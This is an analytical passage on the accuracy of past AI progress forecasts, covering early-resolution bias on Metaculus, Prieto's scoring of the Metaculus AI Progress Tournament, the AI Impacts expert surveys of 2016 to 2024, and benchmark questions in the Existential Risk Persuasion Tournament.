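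Dillon saw only weak evidence of a tendency to expect AI developments too soon. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a study of a tournament that Metaculus was commissioned to run, Prieto (2023) described that evidence as inconclusive.

The record also left out many AI questions that were overdue, meaning that their dates had passed but nobody had resolved them. The person who wrote many of these told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he still had not. Forty is a large number compared with the 64 questions Dillon could use. Milestones are usually announced when they are reached, but someone has to look up whether one was missed, so the overdue questions may well include a disproportionate share of misses. If so, a complete record would show a larger shortfall on the deadline questions, but nobody has checked.

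### Early YES answers to deadline questions

Dillon worried about selection only for the date questions, but deadline questions can also resolve early, usually as YES. If the forecasters in the example above had answered 100 questions with a ten-year deadline, they would have given each milestone a 63% chance. After three years, 26 questions would have resolved, all as YES.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested this by simulating 100,000 events. Each event had its own bell curve of possible dates and a randomly chosen deadline. A perfect forecaster, who knew every curve but not what would happen, stated the chance that each event would occur by its deadline. At ten successive times, Lehmann scored the questions that had resolved so far. At the first nine, events had happened more often than forecast, but at the tenth, when all the deadlines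 had passed, the frequencies matched the forecasts.

He also looked for the bias in real Metaculus data covering questions on all topics. By August 2024, the platform had 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 435,259 forecasts. Thirty-five of these questions had resolved even though their scheduled dates were still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026.

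The 35 questions made up only 1.7% of the set, but including them raised the frequency of events at any given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Including them could only raise the frequency, since all 35 events had happened. The size of the increase depends on how many questions in a set resolve ahead of schedule. It was modest here because nearly all the scheduled dates had passed, whereas 34 of Dillon's 41 date questions were still pending.

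In Dillon's deadline questions, the bias would have weakened his finding. Any early YES answers would have added to the count of 11 events, so removing them would widen the gap between the expected and actual numbers. There were probably few early YES answers, because the questions had horizons of under a year.

Lehmann's remedy is to score only questions whose scheduled date has passed, and to leave out the others even if their answers are already known. The rule is simple and removes the bias completely, but it discards real outcomes and means a long wait to score the longest-range questions. In 2008 the U.S. Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the following 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the Survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at under 10%. Scoring that forecast by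 itself would make the Survey seem to have underestimated the risk, and under Lehmann's rule a fair evaluation has to wait until 2038.

Forecasts that spread probability over time can be checked much sooner. If the Survey had given a separate probability for each year, we could add up the probabilities to date and compare the total with the number of earthquakes so far. Date questions on Metaculus already collect such forecasts. With the full distributions, we can read off F(today), the probability that the event would have happened by now, for every question, including pending ones. Dillon had to work with quartiles, but with the full distributions he could have calculated a single number instead of a range of 5.75 to 16.

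Lehmann notes that Metaculus adjusts its public track record for early-resolution bias. People who download the questions and calculate their own scores have to make the correction themselves.

### Forecasts that run high without the bias

With the early answers removed, another pattern appears that resembles Dillon's shortfall. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, sorted Metaculus questions by hand into 775 with a fixed date, such as elections, and 798 about events that could happen on any day up to a deadline. They kept only questions due to resolve by the time they collected the data, and compared the forecasts of 202 people who had answered many of both kinds. When these people gave a 25% chance, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the any-day events 17.1%. The gap persisted when they compared each forecaster's own results on the two kinds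 of question and balanced the two groups by topic.

AI accounted for only about 3% of the forecasts on any-day events, so the shortfall on AI deadline questions may reflect how people answer deadline questions in general. Applying Hoga and Lehmann's fitted line to Dillon's 41 questions would lower the expected number of events from 17.5 to around 14, which would account for roughly half of the shortfall. This is only a rough check, because the line describes individual forecasters and not community medians. Dillon's earlier *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* also found that people on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, overestimated the chance that questions would resolve positively.

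Hoga and Lehmann attribute overstated forecasts to impatience. A forecaster who expects an event gets credit as soon as it happens, while one who doubts it has to wait for the deadline, so people who prefer early rewards have a reason to overstate the chance. Metaculus has a rule against a related strategy, which its *Scores FAQ* illustrates with the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the landing, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. It therefore counts the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros in the average. This corrects the size of the reward, but forecasters who expect the event still get credit sooner if it happens early.

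The data don't establish that impatience is the cause. Hoga and Lehmann point to a limited set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, where the forecasts were too low. This is evidence that forecasters don't just give high numbers to whatever a question asks. But it fits impatience and a general tendency to overestimate the chance of change equally well, since either would lead people to give low numbers to "nothing will happen". The cause matters for correcting AI forecasts because impatience should distort long-range forecasts more than short-range ones, while a general overestimate of change need not.

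### The dispute over whether the forecasts were near chance

In 2023 the debate shifted from the direction of the errors to their size. In an analysis that March, the community's Brier score was 0.237 in Metaculus' "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 for all questions on the platform. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the AI forecasts were close to random, according to the analysis.

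Metaculus (2023) replied at the end of May that this category held only a small subset of its AI questions. Its staff combined four categories with overlapping names, such as "Computing: AI" and "Computer Science: AI and Machine Learning", to get the 64 yes-or-no questions and the score of 0.207. Both analyses used the same platform and scoring rule, and most of the disagreement came from the choice of categories. If the wider set contained all the questions in the narrow one, the additional questions must have scored better than 0.207 on average.

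The wider set is not obviously better. It covers what AI systems can do, but also, as Metaculus explained, funding for laboratories, company strategies, legislation, export bans and the popularity of research fields. A forecaster can do well on export bans without knowing how fast AI is advancing. Adding such questions makes the score a fuller summary of how the community handles AI news, but less informative about the pace of the technology. Someone who wants to correct forecasts of AI capabilities might reasonably prefer a narrower set, chosen by the questions' subjects rather than their labels.

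The choice of baseline also mattered. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in the narrow category resolved YES. A forecaster who knew that figure in advance and gave it as the answer to every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. This is a harsh standard, because nobody could have known the figure exactly, but it shows that beating 0.25 takes little skill when most questions resolve NO.

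The method of combining forecasts made an even larger difference than the choice of categories. At the time, Metaculus also published a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed probabilities towards 0 or 100%. It scored 0.168 on the narrow category and 0.182 on the wider set. On both sets, then, the forecasts contained information that the community median did not capture.

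Metaculus had stronger evidence from 88 questions whose answers were dates or quantities. The community's continuous ranked probability score on these was 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range. The gap is unlikely to be due to luck, since resampling the questions almost never closed it.

But this comparison also depends on the ranges that question writers choose. The score rescales every range to run from 0 to 1, so a forecaster who is certain of a date and misses by two years scores 0.2 on a ten-year range and 0.05 on a forty-year range. An even spread scores between about 0.08 and 0.33, however long the range is. Wider ranges therefore make the baseline easier to beat.

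The dispute added nothing to Dillon's 2021 findings on the direction of the errors, because neither the Brier score nor its continuous version measures direction. Metaculus' analysts referred readers to his study on that point and said that too few AI questions had resolved since then to tell whether his conclusions still held.

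## A Metaculus tournament with four kinds of AI question

In December 2020 Metaculus opened a tournament whose results give better evidence on the direction of the errors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had commissioned the questions as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. It described four themes: hardware and supercomputing, performance on benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. It also recommended a contract of $121,124 for Hypermind, another forecasting platform, to collaborate with Metaculus. Metaculus listed six advisers, three of them from OpenAI, but did not say who wrote each question.

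Forecasters predicted, for example, the best score on ImageNet (an image-recognition test), the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the number of new preprints on reinforcement learning, and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. These are numeric questions with fixed dates. A question about the best score on 14 June 2021 resolves to that day's score, however fast AI has progressed, so early-resolution bias can't arise.

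The rules of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) also discouraged forecasters from skipping hard questions, since entrants had to answer every question to qualify for a prize. But questions that would resolve after Metaculus had paid the prizes, usually those reaching more than two years ahead, did not affect the ranking. Metaculus told entrants that these might be the most important questions for understanding the future of AI, but entrants could meet the requirement with a careless guess.

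Metaculus set aside $6,500 of the $50,000 in prizes for essays. The rest was for forecasts in three rounds of about 30 questions each, on the short, medium and long term. The largest prize, $20,000, went to the five best forecasters across all three rounds.

### Where the outcome fell in the forecast

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and Javier Prieto scored the forecasts on them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. He used the Metaculus prediction, an aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good track records, as it stood when each question closed. The questions closed between four months and two years before the outcome.

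For each question, he looked up where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome of x or lower. The position of the outcome is

u = F(x) if a higher number means more progress

u = 1 − F(x) if a lower number means more progress

An outcome exactly on the median has u = 0.5. If u = 0.9, the forecast gave a 90% probability to slower progress than actually occurred. When forecasts are well calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5 over many questions. Subtracting 0.5 from u therefore gives a signed error.

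One question was about the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of locating objects in images. The median forecast was 57.4 and the outcome was 58.7, which gives u = 0.97. Another was about perplexity on the WikiText-103 benchmark. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The median forecast for January 2022 was 15.7 and the outcome was 14.8. The forecast probability of a value that low was only 12%, so u = 0.88.

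This measure puts test scores, paper counts and dollar amounts on the same scale. Percentage errors would be hard to average because the error on a single question could outweigh all the others. For example, the median forecast for a question about the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was almost 34 times the outcome.

However, u does not measure the size of a miss, and it depends heavily on how confident the forecast was. The COCO forecast was about 2% too low, but it was so narrow that its signed error is +0.47. The median forecast for the performance per dollar of graphics cards in January 2022 was almost three times too high, but its signed error is −0.5, only slightly larger in magnitude.

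### Opposite errors in different categories

When Prieto pooled all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias. A statistical test could not distinguish the values of u from an even spread between 0 and 1. He also found no bias in an earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, which top forecasters and AI safety experts answered. However, only 34 questions in that series had resolved, too few to divide by subject.

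The tournament questions could be divided, and the categories had errors in opposite directions. These are the averages in Prieto's data:

| Category | Resolved questions | Average u | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 | +0.13 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| Publications | 17 | 0.23 | −0.27 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| All | 69 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

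Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and publications. They also somewhat overestimated the economic indicators, but the error could easily be due to chance.

The 32 benchmark questions provide weaker evidence than 32 independent questions would. They cover just 13 different measures, most of them on two or three dates, and a new record on one date usually affects the answer on the next. If the questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 0.52 to 0.74, which only just excludes 0.5. An interval that accounted for the dependence would be wider and might well include 0.5.

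Prieto's notes suggest why the benchmark forecasts were too low. As weeks passed without a new result, forecasters narrowed their predictions around the current record, and then a paper published after the question closed beat it by an unremarkable amount. A record can't get worse, so forecasters who are too confident that it won't change can only err by predicting too low. In one case, the forecast was below the record already listed on a public leaderboard the whole time the question was open, possibly because forecasters were confused about which results counted.

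If this explanation is right, the bias should be strongest on short-range questions, and the data fit this. The average error was +0.27 on the 11 benchmark questions about June 2021, +0.15 on the ten about January 2022 and −0.03 on the 11 about February 2023. Three of the later outcomes fell at or near the bottom of the range forecasters could choose from, which almost forced u to zero. Without them, the averages are +0.27, +0.23 and +0.08. The groups are small, but a correction based on the June 2021 questions would have overshot for February 2023.

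The best scores on some benchmarks also stopped rising. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, the best score was 90.94 on all three dates, probably because researchers had turned to other tests. Forecasters who expected a further rise by 2023 were wrong, but their error is weak evidence of what AI systems could do by then.

The errors in the other categories had more ordinary causes. The two questions on performance per dollar got the lowest possible u because graphics-card prices rose, and a chip shortage after the pandemic made the rise worse. The same rise had thrown off a forecast in Dillon's study. Without those two questions, the average error on computing power is still −0.20.

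Forecasters expected the number of publications to keep growing exponentially. Their median forecast was 9,582 preprints on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, but researchers posted 8,066. In Dillon's study, extending the trend had worked fairly well for questions of this kind.

Most of the overestimate on economic indicators comes from two questions about share prices in February 2023, after a stock market slump. One was about Alphabet and the other about a fund that holds technology shares. Without these two questions, the average error shrinks to −0.04.

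### Accuracy

The tournament forecasts were less accurate than usual for Metaculus, despite the prize money. Prieto measured this with a log score, based on the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast scores 0 if that density is the same as an even spread of probability over the range would give, and one point more each time the density doubles. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on the platform. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread.

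In the discussion of the study, Mühlbacher of Metaculus thought the comparison with the rest of the platform was somewhat unfair. Many of the tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, and forecasts made closer to the outcome tend to look better. He also pointed out that 70% is better than it sounds. Someone who knows the exact probabilities for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread over the 11 possible totals only two times in three, because one roll in three gives a total (2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12) that is less likely than 1 in 11.

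Prieto found no link between the log score and how far in advance the forecasts were made. This doesn't conflict with the changing error on benchmarks, because the log score, like the Brier score, doesn't record the direction of an error.

### Changing the weights

The pooled error depends on the number of questions of each kind. The table below uses every forecast and outcome in Prieto's data and changes only how much each category counts.

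| Weighting | Benchmarks | Computing power | Publications | Economic indicators | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every resolved question counts equally | 46.4% | 14.5% | 24.6% | 14.5% | −0.06 |
| Every category counts equally | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −0.13 |
| Mostly benchmarks | 75% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | +0.04 |
| Benchmarks only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | +0.13 |

If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, the sign changes when benchmarks make up about 63% of the total. As the covariance identity implies, forecasters would have looked too cautious on a platform that asked mainly about benchmarks, but too bold on one that asked equally about all four subjects.

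Counting every question equally gives more weight to any subject on which someone wrote several versions of the same question. The number of questions is also uncertain. Metaculus lists 90 for the tournament and Prieto counted 111, perhaps because some questions asked for the same quantity on several dates. Counting every category equally avoids this problem, but the result depends on how the categories are divided. Splitting benchmarks into language and images, for example, would raise their combined share of the weight from a quarter to two fifths.

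Another option is to weight the questions by how well they measure AI progress. Prieto's averages are consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while public attention and effects on the world lag behind, but he was unsure that some of the other indicators had much to do with AI. Six of the ten questions about computing power used the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the fastest machines on it had no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers rely on. He also suspected that the number of preprints over six months depends more on conference dates than on growth in the field.

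If we drop every question about the TOP500 and every count of preprints because of these doubts, the average error changes sign, to +0.03 across the remaining 46 questions.

However, conference dates don't explain the errors very well. The average error was −0.16 on the six counts that covered six months and −0.33 on the 11 that covered longer periods, where the timing of conferences should matter less. Forecasters really did expect too many papers. The forecasting record can't show whether the number of papers is a good measure of AI progress.

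Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects on the world, but even someone who is sure that economic effects are what matters would have reason to give these economic questions little weight. An Alphabet share price that falls along with the rest of the market is a poor measure of what AI is doing to the economy.

#### Questions without a decision

Nuño Sempere's criticism suggests another way to choose weights. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, he argued that forecasts are more valuable when someone commissions them to inform a specific decision. For example, knowing how often new companies succeed directly helps a person decide whether to found one. He saw no such link between the tournament's questions and specific decisions. Its first questions included how many papers on natural language processing would appear by January 2030 and how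 much software would contribute to the American economy at the end of that year.

He suggested asking instead whether particular lines of AI safety research would succeed, whether funders would support the same safety organisations again, or how Open Philanthropy would later judge its own grants. He conceded that these might be worse forecasting questions. They are certainly harder to resolve than questions about leaderboard scores, and choosing them would still be a form of selection, based on different criteria.

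The weights are easier to defend when the forecasts inform a particular decision. Someone planning to buy computing hardware should care most about errors on prices and performance, while someone who needs to know when a safety test will become too easy should care about benchmarks. The two could use the same tournament to correct forecasts in opposite directions and both be right. Metaculus wanted a large set of forecasts over many time-frames from which to build a map of the future of AI. That aim is too general to determine how much each question should count.

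### Would the benchmark bias last?

Mühlbacher asked Prieto whether the underestimate on benchmarks was due to chance or a lasting bias, and how likely Metaculus was to be too cautious again on a similar number of new benchmark questions.

Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but he gave no figure for the future. He said progress might slow, though he would not bet on it. He thought it more likely that forecasters had already learned from the experience and become bolder, as he had. He put less trust in the errors on the other subjects, because there were fewer questions and the biggest misses on computing power came from a temporary rise in prices.

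Metaculus then opened a question to test this, asking forecasters to predict the average value of u on a set of AI benchmark questions that had not yet resolved. An answer above 0.5 meant that the community would keep underestimating progress, and one below 0.5 meant that it would expect too much, for example by overreacting to Prieto's study. The new question concerned the community prediction, whereas Prieto had tested the Metaculus prediction, so even a clear result would not be an exact repeat of his analysis.

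Asking the new question could also change its answer. Metaculus reminded forecasters to update their forecasts on the benchmark questions if the predicted average was far from 0.5. If they expected an average of 0.6 and raised their benchmark forecasts, the average would move back towards 0.5 and their prediction of 0.6 would be wrong. An average near 0.5 could therefore mean either that the original bias had been an accident or that the forecasters had corrected it.

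The same problem affects anyone who recalibrates later forecasts, such as the forecasts for 2025 from 421 people in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. If the forecasters have already allowed for past underestimates, applying the old correction again makes their forecasts too bold. Most of the tournament's outcomes also date from before or shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and forecasters have had good reason to revise their expectations since then.

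## Milestones in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of the research group AI Impacts and three colleagues at Oxford and Yale asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach each milestone on a fixed list. Anyone can check the whole list on a single date, which can avoid early-resolution bias.

The organisers wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) suggested that the near-term milestones would later show how reliable the experts were.

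### A list of 32 tasks

The survey listed 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, implement it in less than a year. Each respondent got four tasks at random. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

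Grace and colleagues don't explain how they chose the tasks, except to say that they developed the survey's questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Several task descriptions cite research papers from 2015, and the Angry Birds task comes from an existing AI competition. The list therefore reflects what the field was working on at the time, and the people who suggested questions came from the same community as those who answered them.

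Twelve of the tasks concern language and speech, counting one that involves explaining the moves in a computer game. Seven are games, five involve mathematics, science or programming, three involve images or video, three are physical, and two are about pop songs. The organisers added seven tasks in 2023, none of them games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists additions such as building a payment website, fine-tuning a language model and replicating a machine-learning paper.

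### Nine expected, ten met

Patrick Levermore (2023) of Rethink Priorities scored the list in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed up to a year for a laboratory to carry out a feasible task, so he compared what AI had publicly achieved by then with what respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He used only the answers that gave a year for each probability, because the other version of the question covered only 2026 and later.

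The median answers gave 4 tasks less than a 10% chance by the cut-off, 20 tasks between 10% and 49%, 7 between 50% and 89%, and 1 about 90%. These bands imply between 6 and 17 expected milestones. Levermore estimated where each task fell within its band and got about 9 expected milestones. He judged that 10 had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

Drawing straight lines between the years given for 10%, 50% and 90% also produces a total of about nine and makes it possible to compare different kinds of task.

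| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected | Met, on Levermore's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 12 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Mathematics, science and programming | 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Physical work | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pop songs | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The total looks accurate because errors in opposite directions cancelled, as they did in the tournament that Prieto scored. The researchers expected about four of the games and physical tasks to be achieved, and one was. They expected about five of the other milestones to be achieved, and nine were, so they would have looked much too cautious on those alone. Levermore noticed the same pattern, with AI advancing faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

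Laboratories' lack of interest may explain some of the shortfall on games. The researchers were 90% sure that AI would be able to beat the best humans at Angry Birds within six years. It had not done so by 2023, possibly because no leading laboratory had seriously tried. Respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do a task, but a scorer can usually see only what laboratories did. Levermore therefore thought his count of ten was probably too low.

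The results also loosely fit the earlier model of milestones that look near. The researchers gave eight tasks at least an even chance of being met by the cut-off. If their forecasts were accurate, about five of these and about four of the other 24 would have been met. The actual numbers were four and six. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### What the Brier score measures

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore mostly rounded each probability down to the nearest one for which respondents had given a date. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10, he counted it as a 10% forecast for the years between. The score was 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 (0.27 in his more detailed list), and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. He took this as slight evidence in favour of the experts' dates over much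 earlier or later ones.

This tests whether the researchers got the overall pace about right. It gives much less evidence on whether they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore tested the order by reassigning the forecasts to tasks at random, and got 0.31. But he did this only once, and his result was somewhat worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in ten would match or beat the researchers' score.

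The score also depends on judgments about which milestones had been met. Levermore called these judgments somewhat subjective, and readers disputed several. He first counted StarCraft 2 as met, then changed his mind because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best. He also changed explaining the moves in a game from unmet to met, after accepting that ChatGPT could do it. These two changes left the number of milestones met at ten but raised the Brier score by 0.025. All of the increase came from the second change. The forecast for StarCraft was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, which scores 0.01 if the task is not met and 0.81 if it is.

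Another objection was that the sorting and Python tasks required a system to work out a procedure from limited information, while code-writing models had trained on public code that already contained the procedure. Some readers also thought that ChatGPT could already translate as well as an amateur and write a good high-school history essay, two milestones that Levermore did not count as met. One teacher had rated two of ChatGPT's history essays below average.

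The table below shows how much these disputes matter. It uses the straight-line probabilities instead of the rounded ones, and 95% for any task whose 90% date has passed.

| Verdicts | Every wait 1.5 times longer | Actual forecasts | Every wait 1.5 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sorting and Python not met | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Translation and essay met | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

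Without the rounding, the actual forecasts still do best on Levermore's verdicts, but only by 0.01. If the sorting and Python tasks don't count as met, the researchers would have done slightly better by expecting every milestone later. If translation and the essay do count as met, expecting every milestone sooner would have barely worsened their score. The test can rule out a very large error in the overall pace, but changing two verdicts is enough to change which correction looks better.

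The writer Scott Alexander rescored the list later in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He compared the year each milestone happened with the median forecast, and found that the forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. He concluded that the researchers had no consistent bias.

This comparison suffers from early-resolution bias, because the six early milestones all had median dates of 2026, which was still in the future. His verdicts on two of the six also changed within the article. His table for the 2016 survey lists making a new video of a scene and transcribing speech as achieved, but his table for the next survey lists them as not yet achieved.

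### The same tasks in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents, and in October 2023 with 2,778 from a wider range of conferences and journals. It kept all the 2016 tasks, including any that AI systems might already have achieved. Another team had run a follow-up in 2019 but changed many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

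This produced some strange forecasts. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top poker professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, and the judges whose verdicts Alexander cites agreed that this met the poker milestone. Yet in 2022 the researchers' median forecast for that milestone was still 2027. They also expected AI to group images of unfamiliar objects and write simple Python programs in 2025, although according to the verdicts Alexander cites, it had done both in 2021.

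Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about things that had already happened. Alexander compared these answers with those on five milestones that he counted as met by ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for these five ranged from four to ten years, much like those for the other tasks. Confusion about what the list included can't explain the errors on these five, so it may not be the main explanation for the errors on the other tasks.

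By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none had arrived later. But none could have been late when he scored the list in 2023, because the earliest median date on it was 2024. According to him, the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, which is more telling than the count. Even this overstates how badly they judged the pace of AI, because three of the nine had happened before the survey. The errors on those three show that the researchers didn't know, or didn't accept, what AI could already do.

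Alexander suspected that respondents tend to place a hard but possible task at a comfortable distance, such as six years, whenever someone asks. The median shift in forecast dates between 2016 and 2022 was three years, halfway between the six expected if respondents always did this and the zero expected if they kept to their original dates. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts look good partly because several tasks happened to be about six years away, and the same habit produced bad forecasts in 2022. He also found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached and the actual order.

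Grace and colleagues, who organised the survey, also found that most of the forecast dates they compared had moved later. Of 18 tasks with dates in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, 15 had moved later and three earlier. But between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier.

Misunderstood questions are probably not the full explanation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers had test respondents take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. Grace, who led all the surveys, still advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

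### Every task or every occupation

The same surveys also asked about much broader events. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a point it called high-level machine intelligence. The other asked the same about every occupation. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

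In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks within 45 years and all occupations within 122 years. These figures come from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Among respondents who named years, the simple medians were 40 and 90 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, but the gap between the two milestones is large with either method. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

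Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

Forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. In 2016 the median respondent asked for a year expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 40 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance within 40 years. In 2023 the forecast time until a 50% chance was 17 years among people asked for a year and 34 years among those asked for a probability.

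The wording of the question had the same effect on forecasts for narrow tasks. Researchers asked to name a number of years gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school essay within seven years, but those asked for probabilities put the chance within ten years at 25%. Asking for probabilities produced a lower ten-year chance on 22 of the 32 tasks, a higher one on four and the same on five, with one too close to call.

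Levermore's scoring covers only the respondents who named years. Their answers imply that between 18 and 19 tasks would be feasible by mid-2026, while the probabilities given by the other half imply about 13. If 16 tasks were feasible by then, the first group would seem to have expected too many and the second too few, even though the organisers had assigned the wordings at random.

The fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, still shows a large gap between the broad questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in Hungarian, reports the results from 1,580 respondents. These are the dates by which each survey gave a 50% chance:

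| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

A fair score on the narrow tasks gives no reason to prefer the 45-year forecast for all tasks to the 122-year forecast for all occupations, or the reverse. Suppose scoring had shown that milestones arrived in 0.7 of the forecast time. Applying that ratio to the 2016 answers would shorten 45 years to about 32 and 122 years to about 85, which are still more than 50 years apart. The ratio might apply to only one of the two questions, but AI Impacts noted that it was unclear whether people answered the narrow questions more like the question about all tasks or the one about all occupations.

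The forecasts also changed by different amounts between 2022 and 2023. The predicted dates for the narrow tasks moved earlier by one year on average, the date for all tasks by 13 years, and the date for all occupations by 48 years.

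## Benchmark questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Grace and colleagues had hoped that near-term milestones would show how reliable their experts were. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested a similar idea more directly, by scoring participants on short-range questions and comparing their scores with their expectations for the rest of the century.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, meaning people with high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released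 ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### Where the AI questions came from

The institute asked short-range questions partly to learn about long-range ones. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), it planned to compare people's accuracy on questions about 2024 with their accuracy on those about 2030 and 2050, as the answers came in. The hard part is finding short-range questions that are good proxies for long-run outcomes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this problem, and the problem of slow feedback, shortly before the tournament.

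A short-run question is a useful proxy for long-run AI risk if people who fear AI and people who don't would forecast different answers to it. Many of the tournament's questions didn't meet this condition. The participants most and least concerned about AI disagreed sharply about the chance of extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute found surprisingly high agreement between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect the same benchmark score in 2024, the actual score can't show which group is right about the risk of extinction by 2100.

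The institute doesn't say in its two posts who picked the individual AI questions. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had been running a forecasting contest since 2021 on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks behind the institute's main finding on AI. The organisers may have chosen these benchmarks because forecasters were already following them.

### Four surprises

MATH consists of math contest problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages. The fourth question was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the actual outcomes.

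| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
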